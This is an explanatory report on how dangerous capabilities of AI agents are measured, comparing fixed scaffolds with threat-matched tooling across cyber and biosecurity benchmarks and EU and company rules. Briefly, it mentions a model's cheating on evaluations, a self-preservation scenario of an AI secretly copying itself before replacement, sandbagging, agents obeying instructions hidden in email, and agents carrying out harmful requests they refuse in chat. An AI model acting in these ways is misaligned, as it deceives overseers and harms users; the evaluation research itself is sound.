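The best-known attempt to measure what an attacker could add is *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a group based mainly at Princeton. They criticized most audits of leading models because they "fail to account for the degrees of freedom available to adversaries". They studied five things an attacker can do: let the model attempt a task many times, allow it more steps in each attempt, have it revise its own instructions after a failure, train it further on its own successes, and have it redesign its scaffold.

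Which of these is useful depends on the target. If attackers have copied a program onto their own computer, they can reset it and try again as often as they like. If they are attacking a login page that locks accounts after repeated failures, they get only a few attempts, so they have to improve the model beforehand on practice tasks. Wei and colleagues recommend separate risk assessments for the two situations.

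The researchers tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with downloadable weights, on InterCode CTF, the collection that includes the encrypted program described earlier. After removing ten faulty challenges, they kept 54 for development and 36 for the test. With its basic scaffold, the model solved the test challenges 58% of the time in a single attempt. The researchers then allowed less than $36 of computing, equivalent to eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Performance rose to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or about eight more of the 36 challenges. Having the model revise its instructions between attempts worked best.

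Part of this gain comes from how the researchers counted successes. The baseline is the success rate for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. The budget allowed up to 15 attempts with revised instructions, or 33 with the original ones. This comparison is fair for a copied program, since a real attacker would also keep trying, but the higher figure does not apply to a target that allows only one attempt. The sample is also small, and the challenges come from a competition for high-school students. The margins of error cover variation between attempts at the same challenges, so they do not show how the result would change with different ones.

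Wei and colleagues excluded outside information and stronger models, though an attacker could obtain both, because success with such help would leave it unclear whether the danger came from the model or from the help. Their result therefore supports giving a model more attempts and more computing power, but does not show what web access or a helper model would add. They point out that it is also a cautious estimate of an attacker's options.

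### Whether the gains hold for 2026 models

The 40% figure cannot apply to every newer model. A model that already solves more than about 71% of the challenges cannot achieve a 40% relative gain, because its score would exceed 100%. Testers need harder tasks to measure the effect of extra help on stronger models.

Some evidence suggests that a more elaborate scaffold now adds little on its own. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models with METR's general-purpose ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's simple loop, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of repeated resamplings of the results. GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of resamplings. Neither difference was statistically significant.

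Both companies designed their scaffolds mainly for users who check in on the work, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present. METR's researcher thought modest changes to the prompts might help, so the comparison probably understates what a determined attacker could get from these scaffolds.

The evidence on larger budgets is mixed. The researcher gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, and its estimated time horizon barely changed. But for hacking, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers evaluators to UK AISI work in which larger budgets led to higher success rates. A hacking challenge gives clear feedback when an attempt succeeds, which makes extra attempts more useful. The direction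 of the Princeton result therefore probably still holds for tasks of this kind, if they are hard enough, but its size was measured on one older model and one set of challenges.

### UK AISI's checklist

UK AISI developed its checklist because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often failed to transfer between models and tasks. Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising them across the institute.

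Part of the checklist covers the design of experiments. Researchers establish a baseline because, without one, a high score after weeks of work doesn't show how much the work contributed. They also decide what type of analysis they will do, run a small pilot, and keep test material from leaking into development. They then report their results in a common format, including techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't waste time on them.

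The rest is what UK AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They may also have the model produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of it criticise one another. UK AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this as evolving norms. That seems sensible, since METR's preliminary measurements suggest that the best scaffold depends on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing best in the simple loop and GPT-5 in a more complicated one.

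UK AISI also uses elicitation to represent different attackers. Some have the computing power to run a team of cooperating models but lack the expertise to judge the models' output, while others have expertise but few other resources. By varying the help a model gets, researchers can estimate what each kind of attacker could do. UK AISI thinks elicitation may help with forecasting too, because what a model can do today only with elaborate help may indicate what later models will do.

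### Does "everything" have a limit?

Critics can object that no tester could allow everything, because an attacker might hire specialists or spend a year building a scaffold, and there are always more tools to try.

METR answered this by asking evaluators to state only that they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. They need not rule out every large gain, since METR conceded that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce such a gain within a week. Wei and colleagues instead set a fixed budget. They recommend that testers at least keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

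These limits are workable, but they replace "everything" with a stated amount of effort, which somebody has to choose. The Princeton researchers deliberately kept their budget very small to show how much $36 could buy. They also cite an estimate that ransomware alone brings attackers over a billion dollars a year, so a tester who stopped at $36 would be preparing only for hobbyists. The view is most convincing when the tester names the attacker and the budget, although this brings it close to the view that tools should match a particular threat. Naming them still doesn't settle whether a low score can rule out danger.

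A tester who takes this view should also exclude some assistance that is easy to obtain, such as a published walkthrough for an old challenge, because real targets don't come with walkthroughs.

### Does tuning the help inflate the score?

If a tester rewrites a prompt forty times and reports the best result, that result partly reflects luck and quirks of the test tasks that no real target shares. The usual remedy is to tune the AI's assistance on one set of tasks and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests setting aside two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It wrote this guidance mainly for simpler automated tests, but says the practices also apply to many tests of agents with tools.

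This split would make the final score less precise. It would leave 16 to 23 of the 78 challenges in Inspect Evals' version of InterCode for that score, so a single flag found by luck would change the result by four to six percentage points.

With a separate test set, too much tuning can even lower the reported score, because a scaffold fitted too closely to the practice tasks may do worse on new ones. METR therefore treats a practice score far above the test score as a warning, and advises evaluators to also try a less closely fitted scaffold. But separate sets don't help with quirks that all the tasks share. If every challenge comes from the same competition, the tester may build a scaffold that does well in that competition but is mediocre at hacking in general.

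METR's procedure is more exposed to the objection because it allows evaluators to repair spurious failures on the test set, whereas the international network tells evaluators not to look at their final tasks while tuning. METR's rule is reasonable, since a scaffold crash is not evidence of what the model can do. But an evaluator who is too generous can turn real failures into successes, and METR acknowledged that its procedure would then overestimate the model. Evaluators could limit the damage by publishing the scores before and after such repairs, much as METR published separate estimates for its different ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

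## The case for giving every model the same fixed tools

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR chooses a scaffold for each model separately, from options that include Claude Code and Codex. This brings out more of what each model can do but makes the models hard to compare.

Suppose model A scores 70% in its best scaffold, and model B scores 60% in a different one. Write S(A, 1) for A's score in scaffold 1, and so on. The ten-point gap has two parts:

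S(A, 1) − S(B, 2) = [S(A, 1) − S(B, 1)] + [S(B, 1) − S(B, 2)]

Model A scored 70% in scaffold 1, and model B scored 60% in a different scaffold. The ten-point gap combines the difference between the models in the same scaffold with the effect of the change of scaffold on B. Nobody has tested B in scaffold 1, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from each. A is better by ten points in scaffold 1 if B would also have scored 60% there, but B is better if it would have scored 75%. Testing both models in scaffold 1 removes the effect of the scaffold change from the comparison.

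In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept only two ways of comparing models on long tasks. Testers can use one fixed scaffold for all the models, or run every model in several scaffolds and report how the results vary.

A fixed scaffold also removes the advantage a developer gets from using its own. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, in an academic scaffold called SWE-agent, and 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold. Anyone who compared the higher figure with a rival's SWE-agent score would credit the model with gains that came from xAI's scaffold. In a dangerous-capability test, the developer may prefer a weak scaffold, and a fixed public one removes that choice too.

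Fixed tools also let another laboratory repeat the test from a published configuration file, and let a tester compare this year's model with last year's without rerunning the old one. Testing ten models takes ten benchmark runs with one scaffold and seventy with seven. METR's tailored procedure typically takes at least one to two weeks for each model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test.

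### What the tester has to hold constant

Evaluators need to specify a scaffold's settings as well as its name. *ProgramBench* (2026), a test of rebuilding software from scratch, runs models in a scaffold called mini-SWE-agent and allows each command three minutes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scaffold with its default limit of 30 seconds. A slow computation might therefore finish in one test and be cut off in the other.

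A full specification covers at least the following:

- the tool list, including the description of each tool that the model sees
- the result format, meaning how output and error messages return to the model
- the budgets for tokens, tool calls, turns and time
- the reasoning effort, or how much the model may think before it acts
- the stopping rule, which determines what ends a run

Reasoning effort is especially hard to equalise. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) requested "high" effort in every scaffold they compared, but they caution that the same label may not produce the same amount of thinking. The leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini* defines low, medium and high effort as 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens, but only for non-OpenAI models.

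### How fixed limits alter a score

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits can matter in *ToolBottleneckBench*. They tested 21 configurations, each a model with its provider and settings, on invented office tasks involving accounts, emails, files and calendars, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. They kept the facts and the correct decision the same and varied one feature at a time: the size of the catalogue from which a search program picked tools, the number of tools shown to the model, the number of steps required, or the format of the returned records.

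All the main runs had the same limits. A model could produce up to 1,024 tokens per response and use up to 128,000 per task. It could make two more tool calls than the task required, and take two more turns than that. The software ended any run that could no longer succeed within the call limit.

Showing a model 128 tools instead of 8 lowered its success rate by 12.3 percentage points on average when the menu shrank to the relevant tools after the model's first correct call. When the full menu stayed visible, the loss was 17.5 points. Most of the loss came from runs that hit the limit on response length, rather than from models getting confused by the long menu. With 8 tools, 1.6% of runs hit the limit, and with 128 tools 13.6% did. Of the 411 runs that hit it with 128 tools, 391 ended before the model had called any tool. Where providers reported reasoning tokens, 70% of the first responses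 cut off in this way contained only reasoning.

The researchers then raised the limit on response length sixteenfold. For the six configurations that had hit it most often, the loss from the long menu fell from 43.7 points to 2.7. In a separate trial, a fourfold increase hardly helped the two worst-affected models, because they still ran out of tokens in at least a fifth of their long-menu runs. A tester who loosens a limit somewhat and sees little change therefore can't conclude that the limit was harmless.

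The token budget for the whole task had an even clearer effect. Models succeeded 91.2%, 87.5% and 85.0% of the time on tasks that needed at least 2, 6 or 14 calls. They never succeeded on tasks that needed 30 calls, where 69 of the 80 runs exceeded the budget. If these calls had been steps in a cyberattack, a reader who saw only the score might have concluded that current models can't carry out long attacks.

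Across the study, 91.5% of failures occurred when a run hit one of the limits or the software stopped a hopeless run, and only 5.5% were wrong conclusions. The result format mattered much less, and its largest average effect was 3.7 points. These figures depend on the budgets, and 1,024 tokens is very tight for a model that reasons at length. Li and colleagues allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output in one of their scaffolds. But limits can cause failures in other evaluations too, and they can also distort comparisons between models. Some providers count reasoning towards the response limit and others don't, so the same limit can give models different allowances.

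### Minimal reference scaffolds

Testers who want a common scaffold often choose a very small one, so that the model does as much of the work as possible. The best-known is mini-SWE-agent, the 100-line program among the eleven scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues examined. It has a loop, one prompt template, a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its only tool runs commands, whereas Claude Code has 43 tools.

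SWE-bench, the project behind the 500 software problems, runs every model in mini-SWE-agent to allow what it calls an "apples-to-apples comparison". *ProgramBench* also uses mini-SWE-agent, on the grounds that it contains no specially crafted tools or prompts that could favour particular models. This slightly overstates the scaffold's neutrality. According to *You don't need long context* (2026), mini-SWE-agent's system prompt describes a software engineering workflow, and the researchers replaced those instructions when they adapted the scaffold to other kinds of task. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) describes a simpler scaffold, with a two-sentence prompt and no guidance about testing, and treats mini-SWE-agent as an example of careful human design.

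Models now do very well in mini-SWE-agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores with it on SWE-bench Verified that range from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 82.6% for GPT-5.5. Dan and colleagues tested longer software tasks, after repairing or removing those with faulty instructions or scoring. Five models in mini-SWE-agent solved between 87.2% and 97.5% of the 642 tasks, with Kimi K3 scoring highest. The best result in any scaffold was 99.4%, by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. As with models A and B, both the model and the scaffold differ between these two top results.

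A developer's own scaffold is not always better. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a test of engineering work on the software that runs AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored lower and cost more in their developers' scaffolds than in mini-SWE-agent, though they finished sooner. All of this evidence comes from software engineering, where a command line is enough for most of the work. It probably carries over to many hacking tasks, but it is weak evidence about tasks that need specialist biological software or literature searches.

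### Stable ranks and shifting scores

A fixed scaffold would be especially useful if models ranked in the same order with other scaffolds. The most relevant study is Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. It aimed to make testing cheaper by using a subset of a benchmark's tasks to predict how an agent, meaning a model together with its scaffold, would do on the whole benchmark.

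In the scaffold test, Ndzomga selected the tasks and fitted the predictions using agents from all scaffolds but one, then applied them to agents in the scaffold left out. The outcome is measured with R² and Spearman's ρ. R² is 1 if the predicted scores are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average. Spearman's ρ is 1 if the predicted and actual rankings are identical.

| What Ndzomga left out | Rank order (ρ) | Scores (R²) |
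|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One whole scaffold at a time | 0.92 | 0.65 |

With a new scaffold, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but about 90% of pairs of agents were still in the right order. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² for the predicted scores fell below zero while the rank correlation ρ stayed above 0.90. These figures use the best task-selection method for each benchmark. A simple explanation is that a scaffold may add ten points to every score, or stretch the whole scale, without changing the agents' order. Ndzomga also found that testers could drop 44–70% of the tasks and still rank agents well if they kept the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had solved.

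The result supports a fixed scaffold less strongly than it first appears to. Ndzomga showed that a subset of tasks can rank agents in an unfamiliar scaffold, but the models could still rank in a different order there. The study did not move a set of models from one scaffold to another, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds each.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds. Rankings in the middle of the table were less stable, with Kimi K3 tied for third in one scaffold and ninth in another. Ranks therefore seem fairly dependable when one model is clearly ahead, but much less so among models a few points apart.

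Even perfectly stable ranks would not show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose a company will add safeguards to any model that can complete at least half of a set of attack tasks. In one scaffold, model A completes 40% and model B 30%. In a better one, they complete 70% and 55%. A customer who wants the more capable model would choose A either way, but the company would add safeguards to neither model based on the first result and to both based on the second. A rank also depends on which other models are in the list, and the lowest-ranked model may still be dangerous. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability. Epoch AI similarly considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models, but thinks that assessing the limits of current capability requires leading products such as Claude Code.

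### Identical tools may not be equally suitable

The main objection to fixed tools is that the same conditions can be harder for some models than for others, just as a printed exam is harder for a blind student. Psychologists discuss this under the name measurement invariance. A test is invariant if a given score means the same ability in every group. More exactly, among people with the same ability, the chance of getting any particular score must not depend on the group:

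P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In the simplest case, the expected score is *a* + *b* × ability, where *b* is positive and everyone has the same *a* and *b*. For AI models, each model or model family can count as a group. Fixing the scaffold gives every group the same conditions but not the same *a* and *b*. If one model often mistypes a command that the scaffold requires, its *a* is lower, and it scores below an equally capable model that doesn't.

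Li and colleagues found that the scaffold OpenHands, which ends a run if the model repeats the same failing action several times, ended 55 runs for this reason. In 48 of them the model was Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to be inserted. On one task, the rule stopped Kimi after it had designed its solution but before it had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds. Formatting the edit command was only an access skill for that task, and anyone who wanted to misuse Kimi could choose another scaffold.

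Minimal scaffolds have the same problem, because leaving more to the model favours models that have learned to manage without help. One lean scaffold in the study, PI, sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block the whole run. GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own time limits on most commands, did well with PI.

Changes in models' ranking between scaffolds are evidence about whether the scaffolds are invariant. If two scaffolds measured the same ability and each was invariant, the more capable model would have the higher expected score in both. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30 points in PI on the same 63 command-line tasks. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so at least one of the two scaffolds probably puts one of the models at a disadvantage. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also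 reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the models' ranking.

Other reversals are less convincing. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds and counted six reversals in nine comparisons. But they had chosen models of similar ability, and three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts. Dan and colleagues also ran three models in three scaffolds and found that the pairing of model and scaffold explained only 0.36% of the variation in results, while the model explained 2.65%. Those models solved most of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for a reversal.

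Psychologists can check invariance, meaning whether a test measures an ability the same way in different groups, by comparing the test with another measure of that ability. For models, the other available scores were also obtained with some scaffold. Evaluators can run the models in several scaffolds, but then they do much of the work that a single fixed scaffold would have avoided.

### Publishing the fixed condition beside others

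Supporters of fixed tools can accept the objection and still publish the fixed-tool results as a reference point beside others. SWE-bench already does something like this. Its default view of the Verified set shows results for every model in the same mini-SWE-agent environment, and a broader leaderboard accepts any system.

Suppose last year's model scored 45% on a dangerous-capability test in the fixed scaffold, and the new model scores 60%. Another team, using whatever works best, gets 80% from the new model. The rise from 45% to 60% comes from the model, since nothing else changed, although the new model may suit that scaffold better without being more capable in general. The 80% is the figure to compare with a danger threshold. The fixed test takes little effort to run, so it can also serve as an alarm, with a sharp rise prompting the developer to start a fuller investigation. A flat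 score would not rule out a dangerous improvement, since a rule like the one that stopped Kimi could be hiding it.

Readers need to know the test conditions to judge the reference score. Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that describes the scaffold under seven headings, including tools, budgets, handling of long conversations and checks on the model's output. Xu and colleagues recommend also reporting how often each configuration reaches the response limit. Reporting this would have exposed the problem in their own test, where GLM-5.3 reached the limit in 56% of runs with the long menu and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

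Zhang and colleagues prefer disclosure to a single scaffold for the whole field, because any standard scaffold suits some models better than others and leaves out improvements in scaffolds. But they acknowledge that disclosure alone may not address the problem of people choosing a scaffold to get the result they want. A fixed reference condition is useful for that reason, particularly when developers test their own models.

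A common scaffold cannot make different benchmarks comparable. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that developers had used for three of their newest models. Only two of the eight benchmarks with enough documentation explicitly stated the ability they were meant to measure.

Fixed conditions also go out of date. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, environments and token limits of its SWE-bench Verified test, and scores rose significantly. According to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI retested key models under the new version and removed the older results from its default graph. Models it did not retest therefore dropped out of the main comparison. To preserve a long record, a tester needs to run at least a few models under both versions to see how much of the rise came from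 the upgrade.

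## The case for matching the tools to the threat or the use

Someone who uses an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network, also relies on a scaffold, other software, a budget and what they already know. Those resources may not resemble either the best available toolchain or a standard one. Some evaluators therefore argue that a test should give the model only the help its likely user would have.

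Their best argument concerns numbers of attackers. The extra attacks that a model makes possible are the sum, over every kind of attacker, of

attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it)

Suppose novices make 100 attack attempts a year, never succeeding without the model and succeeding 2% of the time with it. State-backed teams make 10 attempts a year, and the model raises their success rate from 55% to 60%. On average, the model then adds two successful attacks a year by novices and half an attack by state-backed teams. A tester who tried only the best toolchain would report the 60%, although state-backed teams reach 55% without the model, and would miss the 2% that accounts for most of the added attacks. This estimate is crude because it treats all attacks as equally harmful and ignores people who attempt an attack only because the model exists, but even a crude estimate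 needs a separate success rate for each kind of attacker.

Threat-matched testing gives the AI the tools a particular attacker would have. Use-matched testing reproduces an ordinary deployment, such as an office assistant that can read and send a company's email, and also covers harm that no user intended.

### One hospital, four users

Suppose a tester builds a replica of a hospital's network to find out whether someone could use a model to reach the patient records. The help the model may use depends on the kind of person the tester has in mind.

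| User | Version of the model | Scaffold and tools | Budget | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | The public version, with its safeguards | A consumer app, web search and free security software | A few hundred dollars | Pastes in error messages but can't judge the answers |
| Criminal group | The public version with its safeguards bypassed, or a model with downloadable weights | A customised scaffold, commercial tools and helper models | Tens of thousands of dollars | A specialist who notices dead ends |
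| State | Possibly stolen weights, trained further | Purpose-built software and private knowledge of flaws | Millions of dollars | A full-time team |
| Hospital administrator | The product as sold | Email, support tickets and the administrator's own access rights | Normal usage limits | A busy employee who approves most requests |

Testers can easily get the human contribution wrong. If an experienced tester plays the novice and steers the model away from a dead end, the tester has supplied expertise that the novice lacks. The state's team might reach the records without the model, so the tester also needs to know how often the team would succeed without it.

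The administrator's agent has the weakest hacking tools in the table, but it starts with access that the other three would have to break in to get, so its skill at breaking in hardly matters. The tester would want to know whether it deletes records by mistake or follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in an incoming email. Both depend partly on what the model tends to do, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure.

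### Why a bare model's answers are weak evidence about agents

Many safety tests describe a situation to a bare model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers do not predict how an agent built on the same model would behave. Relying on the answers means assuming that a model's responses to written descriptions carry over to its behaviour in real situations once it has a scaffold. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization.

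In their example of a question about self-preservation, the model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. An agent in the same position would instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about an upgrade, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment instructions. It would have to work out for itself that the upgrade affects it, and nobody would present copying itself as an option.

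Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young group the differences into four categories. An agent's inputs are longer and messier, and they rarely make clear what is morally important. Its outputs are sequences of actions that may each look harmless, whereas a questionnaire usually offers a few fixed answers. It interacts with its surroundings over many steps and adjusts to what happens. Its internal processing also differs, because the scaffold prompts it to plan and gives it a memory.

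They cite experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried out the same requests when acting as agents, without needing a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). Capability can also change a lot. In another study they cite, a scaffold raised the share of OpenAI's o1-preview solutions that beat the median human on a set of machine-learning contests from 13.6% to 59.1%.

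The paper is about propensities, sets capability tests aside, and describes its evidence as preliminary. Much of its reasoning still applies to a dangerous-capability test in which a bare model only describes an attack, because the model gets no feedback and cannot correct a failed step. The finding on refusals is also relevant, because a tester who counts a refusal in a chat as a failure may be recording something that disappears when the same model runs in a scaffold. The paper doesn't settle which scaffold to use, and an unrealistic one could be as misleading as a questionnaire.

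### Tool use in two biosecurity benchmarks

Widely used biology tests mostly consist of short-answer or multiple-choice questions. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have instead built two benchmarks around tool use. The first, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), lists "test AIs as agents" among its design principles, on the grounds that people now rarely use language models without tools. Each of its three tasks has its own toolset. All three include a command line and Python, two include web search, and a task on programming a laboratory robot adds a simulator where the model can check its work.

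Excluding refusals, the models scored above the median human expert on every task. The experts had up to five hours per task and could not use AI. The models did best on tasks with published protocols and worst on a problem without one. Several models refused most or all attempts at some tasks, so we can infer little from those results about what they could do.

Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task on a routine procedure in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions. A human assistant described the setup and passed back any error messages, but did not correct the code. All three attempts worked, a better rate than in the simulated test. The researchers suspect that the model could have checked its work thoroughly in the simulator but did not always do so. Almost any user could repeatedly run the code and report errors, but fully automated tests omit this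 form of assistance.

The second benchmark, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), tests language models together with biological AI models. The latter are specialised programs that, for example, predict the structure of a protein. According to the paper, biosecurity assessments have mostly examined the two separately. That leaves out the danger that a language model could operate the specialised programs for people who don't know how. ABLE therefore has language models use such programs, or interpret their results, in a protein-design project divided into a planning task and eight further steps.

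Seven of the 15 models refused everything. Only Gemini 3 Pro got a perfect score at least once on each of the eight steps, with ten tries at each. Cai and colleagues suggest estimating the chance of completing the whole project by multiplying the success rates for the steps, which gives about 3% for Gemini 3 Pro. That figure is rough because it rests on few tries and assumes that success at one step doesn't affect success at the next.

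ABLE also gives the model the correct results of earlier steps wherever it needs them. An expert could catch and fix a wrong intermediate result, but a novice probably couldn't, so ABLE's estimate is likely to be too high for a novice working alone.

ABLE also contains an error in the other direction. Two models with downloadable weights, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.2, often stopped before using any tools. On one hands-on step, DeepSeek averaged 0.29 over all runs and 0.97 over the runs in which it did not stop early. A real user would tell it to carry on, so the higher figure is probably closer to what a persistent user would get, although it is based on few runs.

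These benchmarks are good evidence that models should be tested with tools. They are weaker evidence that the tools should match those of a particular attacker, because each task has one toolset and neither benchmark compares the tools a novice would have with those of a well-funded team. How much the biological tools themselves contribute is a separate question.

### What the EU's code asks for

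The European Union's code for general-purpose AI includes both kinds of matching. Companies that sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree in an appendix on elicitation to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the relevant risk scenario, and must also match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tool access.

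Expected use is broader than a company's own plans. It includes products the company is considering, and also products others have built on similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model. A developer whose rivals' models run inside coding agents would therefore find it hard to justify testing its own model only as a chatbot. The European Commission's AI Act help desk cites this part of the appendix among the places where the code deals with agents.

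The code doesn't name attackers or particular tools. Signatories write their own risk scenarios, and the appendix lists scaffolding, tools, computing time, rate limits, fine-tuning and prompt engineering only as examples of what to adapt. But the state-of-the-art requirement covers all of these evaluations, so on a natural reading a company can't justify a poor scaffold by basing its scenario on an unskilled attacker. The appendix explicitly guards against scores that are too low, but only a general requirement that evaluations have internal and external validity guards against misattribution.

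Under another appendix, evaluators should get enough computing power for long and repeated runs, engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that lower a score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods.

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list of signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's obligations in some other way.

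Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those obligations by evaluating models itself, restricting access to the market and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent companies the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

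American guidance is less specific about attackers. CAISI advises setting standard expectations for what agents may use, but it bases this advice on the benchmark, so the advice fits the case for fixed tools better. Its parent agency, NIST, has drafted guidelines on managing misuse (AI 800-1). The research organisation GovAI, commenting on the draft, urged NIST to recommend how monitoring after release should account for AI agents.

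### Actors and tools in the companies' rules

OpenAI is the most explicit about tools. Its Preparedness Framework calls for the best scaffolds currently available but ties them to the adversary in the company's threat model, so it combines the highest-score approach with some matching. The framework assumes less human help at the top of its cybersecurity scale. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that "with the right tools and access" it no longer needs a person to guide each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, so these rules may soon change.

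The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July describes the actors in more detail. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the actors are people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. For new kinds, the actor is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The policy compares what that team could do with the model to what the team could do if the best AI available were from 2023. For AI that can automate research, the actors include users backed by leading states.

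Anthropic commits to less about the tests themselves. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on detailed arguments for safety instead. This lets its testers adopt better tools as they appear, but it also makes it harder for an outsider to object when the testers leave a tool out. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is.

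The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' reports with the EU code's appendix on elicitation. Google DeepMind reported using scaffolds and tools in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 10 to 50 attempts at each challenge. Anthropic reported giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 a code editor and a terminal for cyber tests, and revising the prompts for chemical and biological tests after studying failures. OpenAI reported allowing GPT-5 up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges, but did not specify which tests used its scaffolds and custom training. The institute found no mention of such measures for the models it examined from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

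A reader can't tell from a list like this which attacker the tools represent. For example, a state might make far more than fifty attempts, and a novice far fewer.

### Guesses, combinations and ageing results

Outsiders rarely know what software a criminal group uses, and states keep their tools secret, so a tester who matches tools to a threat has to guess. Guessing is easiest for novices, because anyone can check what a novice could download for free or rent for a few hundred dollars. Investigations of past attacks offer some evidence about criminal groups. There is little evidence about states, so it is sensible to assume a well-equipped team and state that assumption. Testers who choose a standard scaffold are also guessing, because they assume its results hold for real attackers, and they seldom say so.

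A more serious worry is that a developer could pick an ill-equipped attacker because it suits the developer. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that companies already decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. For toolchains, a company might have to list the attackers it considered, the tools it gave each one and the tools it left out. The company's assumptions could still be wrong, but a specialist could immediately spot an unrealistic one, such as a criminal gang without web access.

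Four users, five scaffolds, three toolsets and three budgets make 180 combinations, but testers may not need to run them all. A state can do anything a novice can, including using the novice's tools. If the model reaches the patient records with the novice's toolchain, the criminal group and the state could reach them too. It therefore makes sense to start with the novice and test better-equipped attackers only for what the novice's results leave open.

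It is less safe to assume that a model that fails with the state's large toolset would also fail with a smaller one. Xu and colleagues' tests with long tool menus suggest that it might succeed. A tester can reduce this risk by letting the model, or the person directing it, hide tools they don't need.

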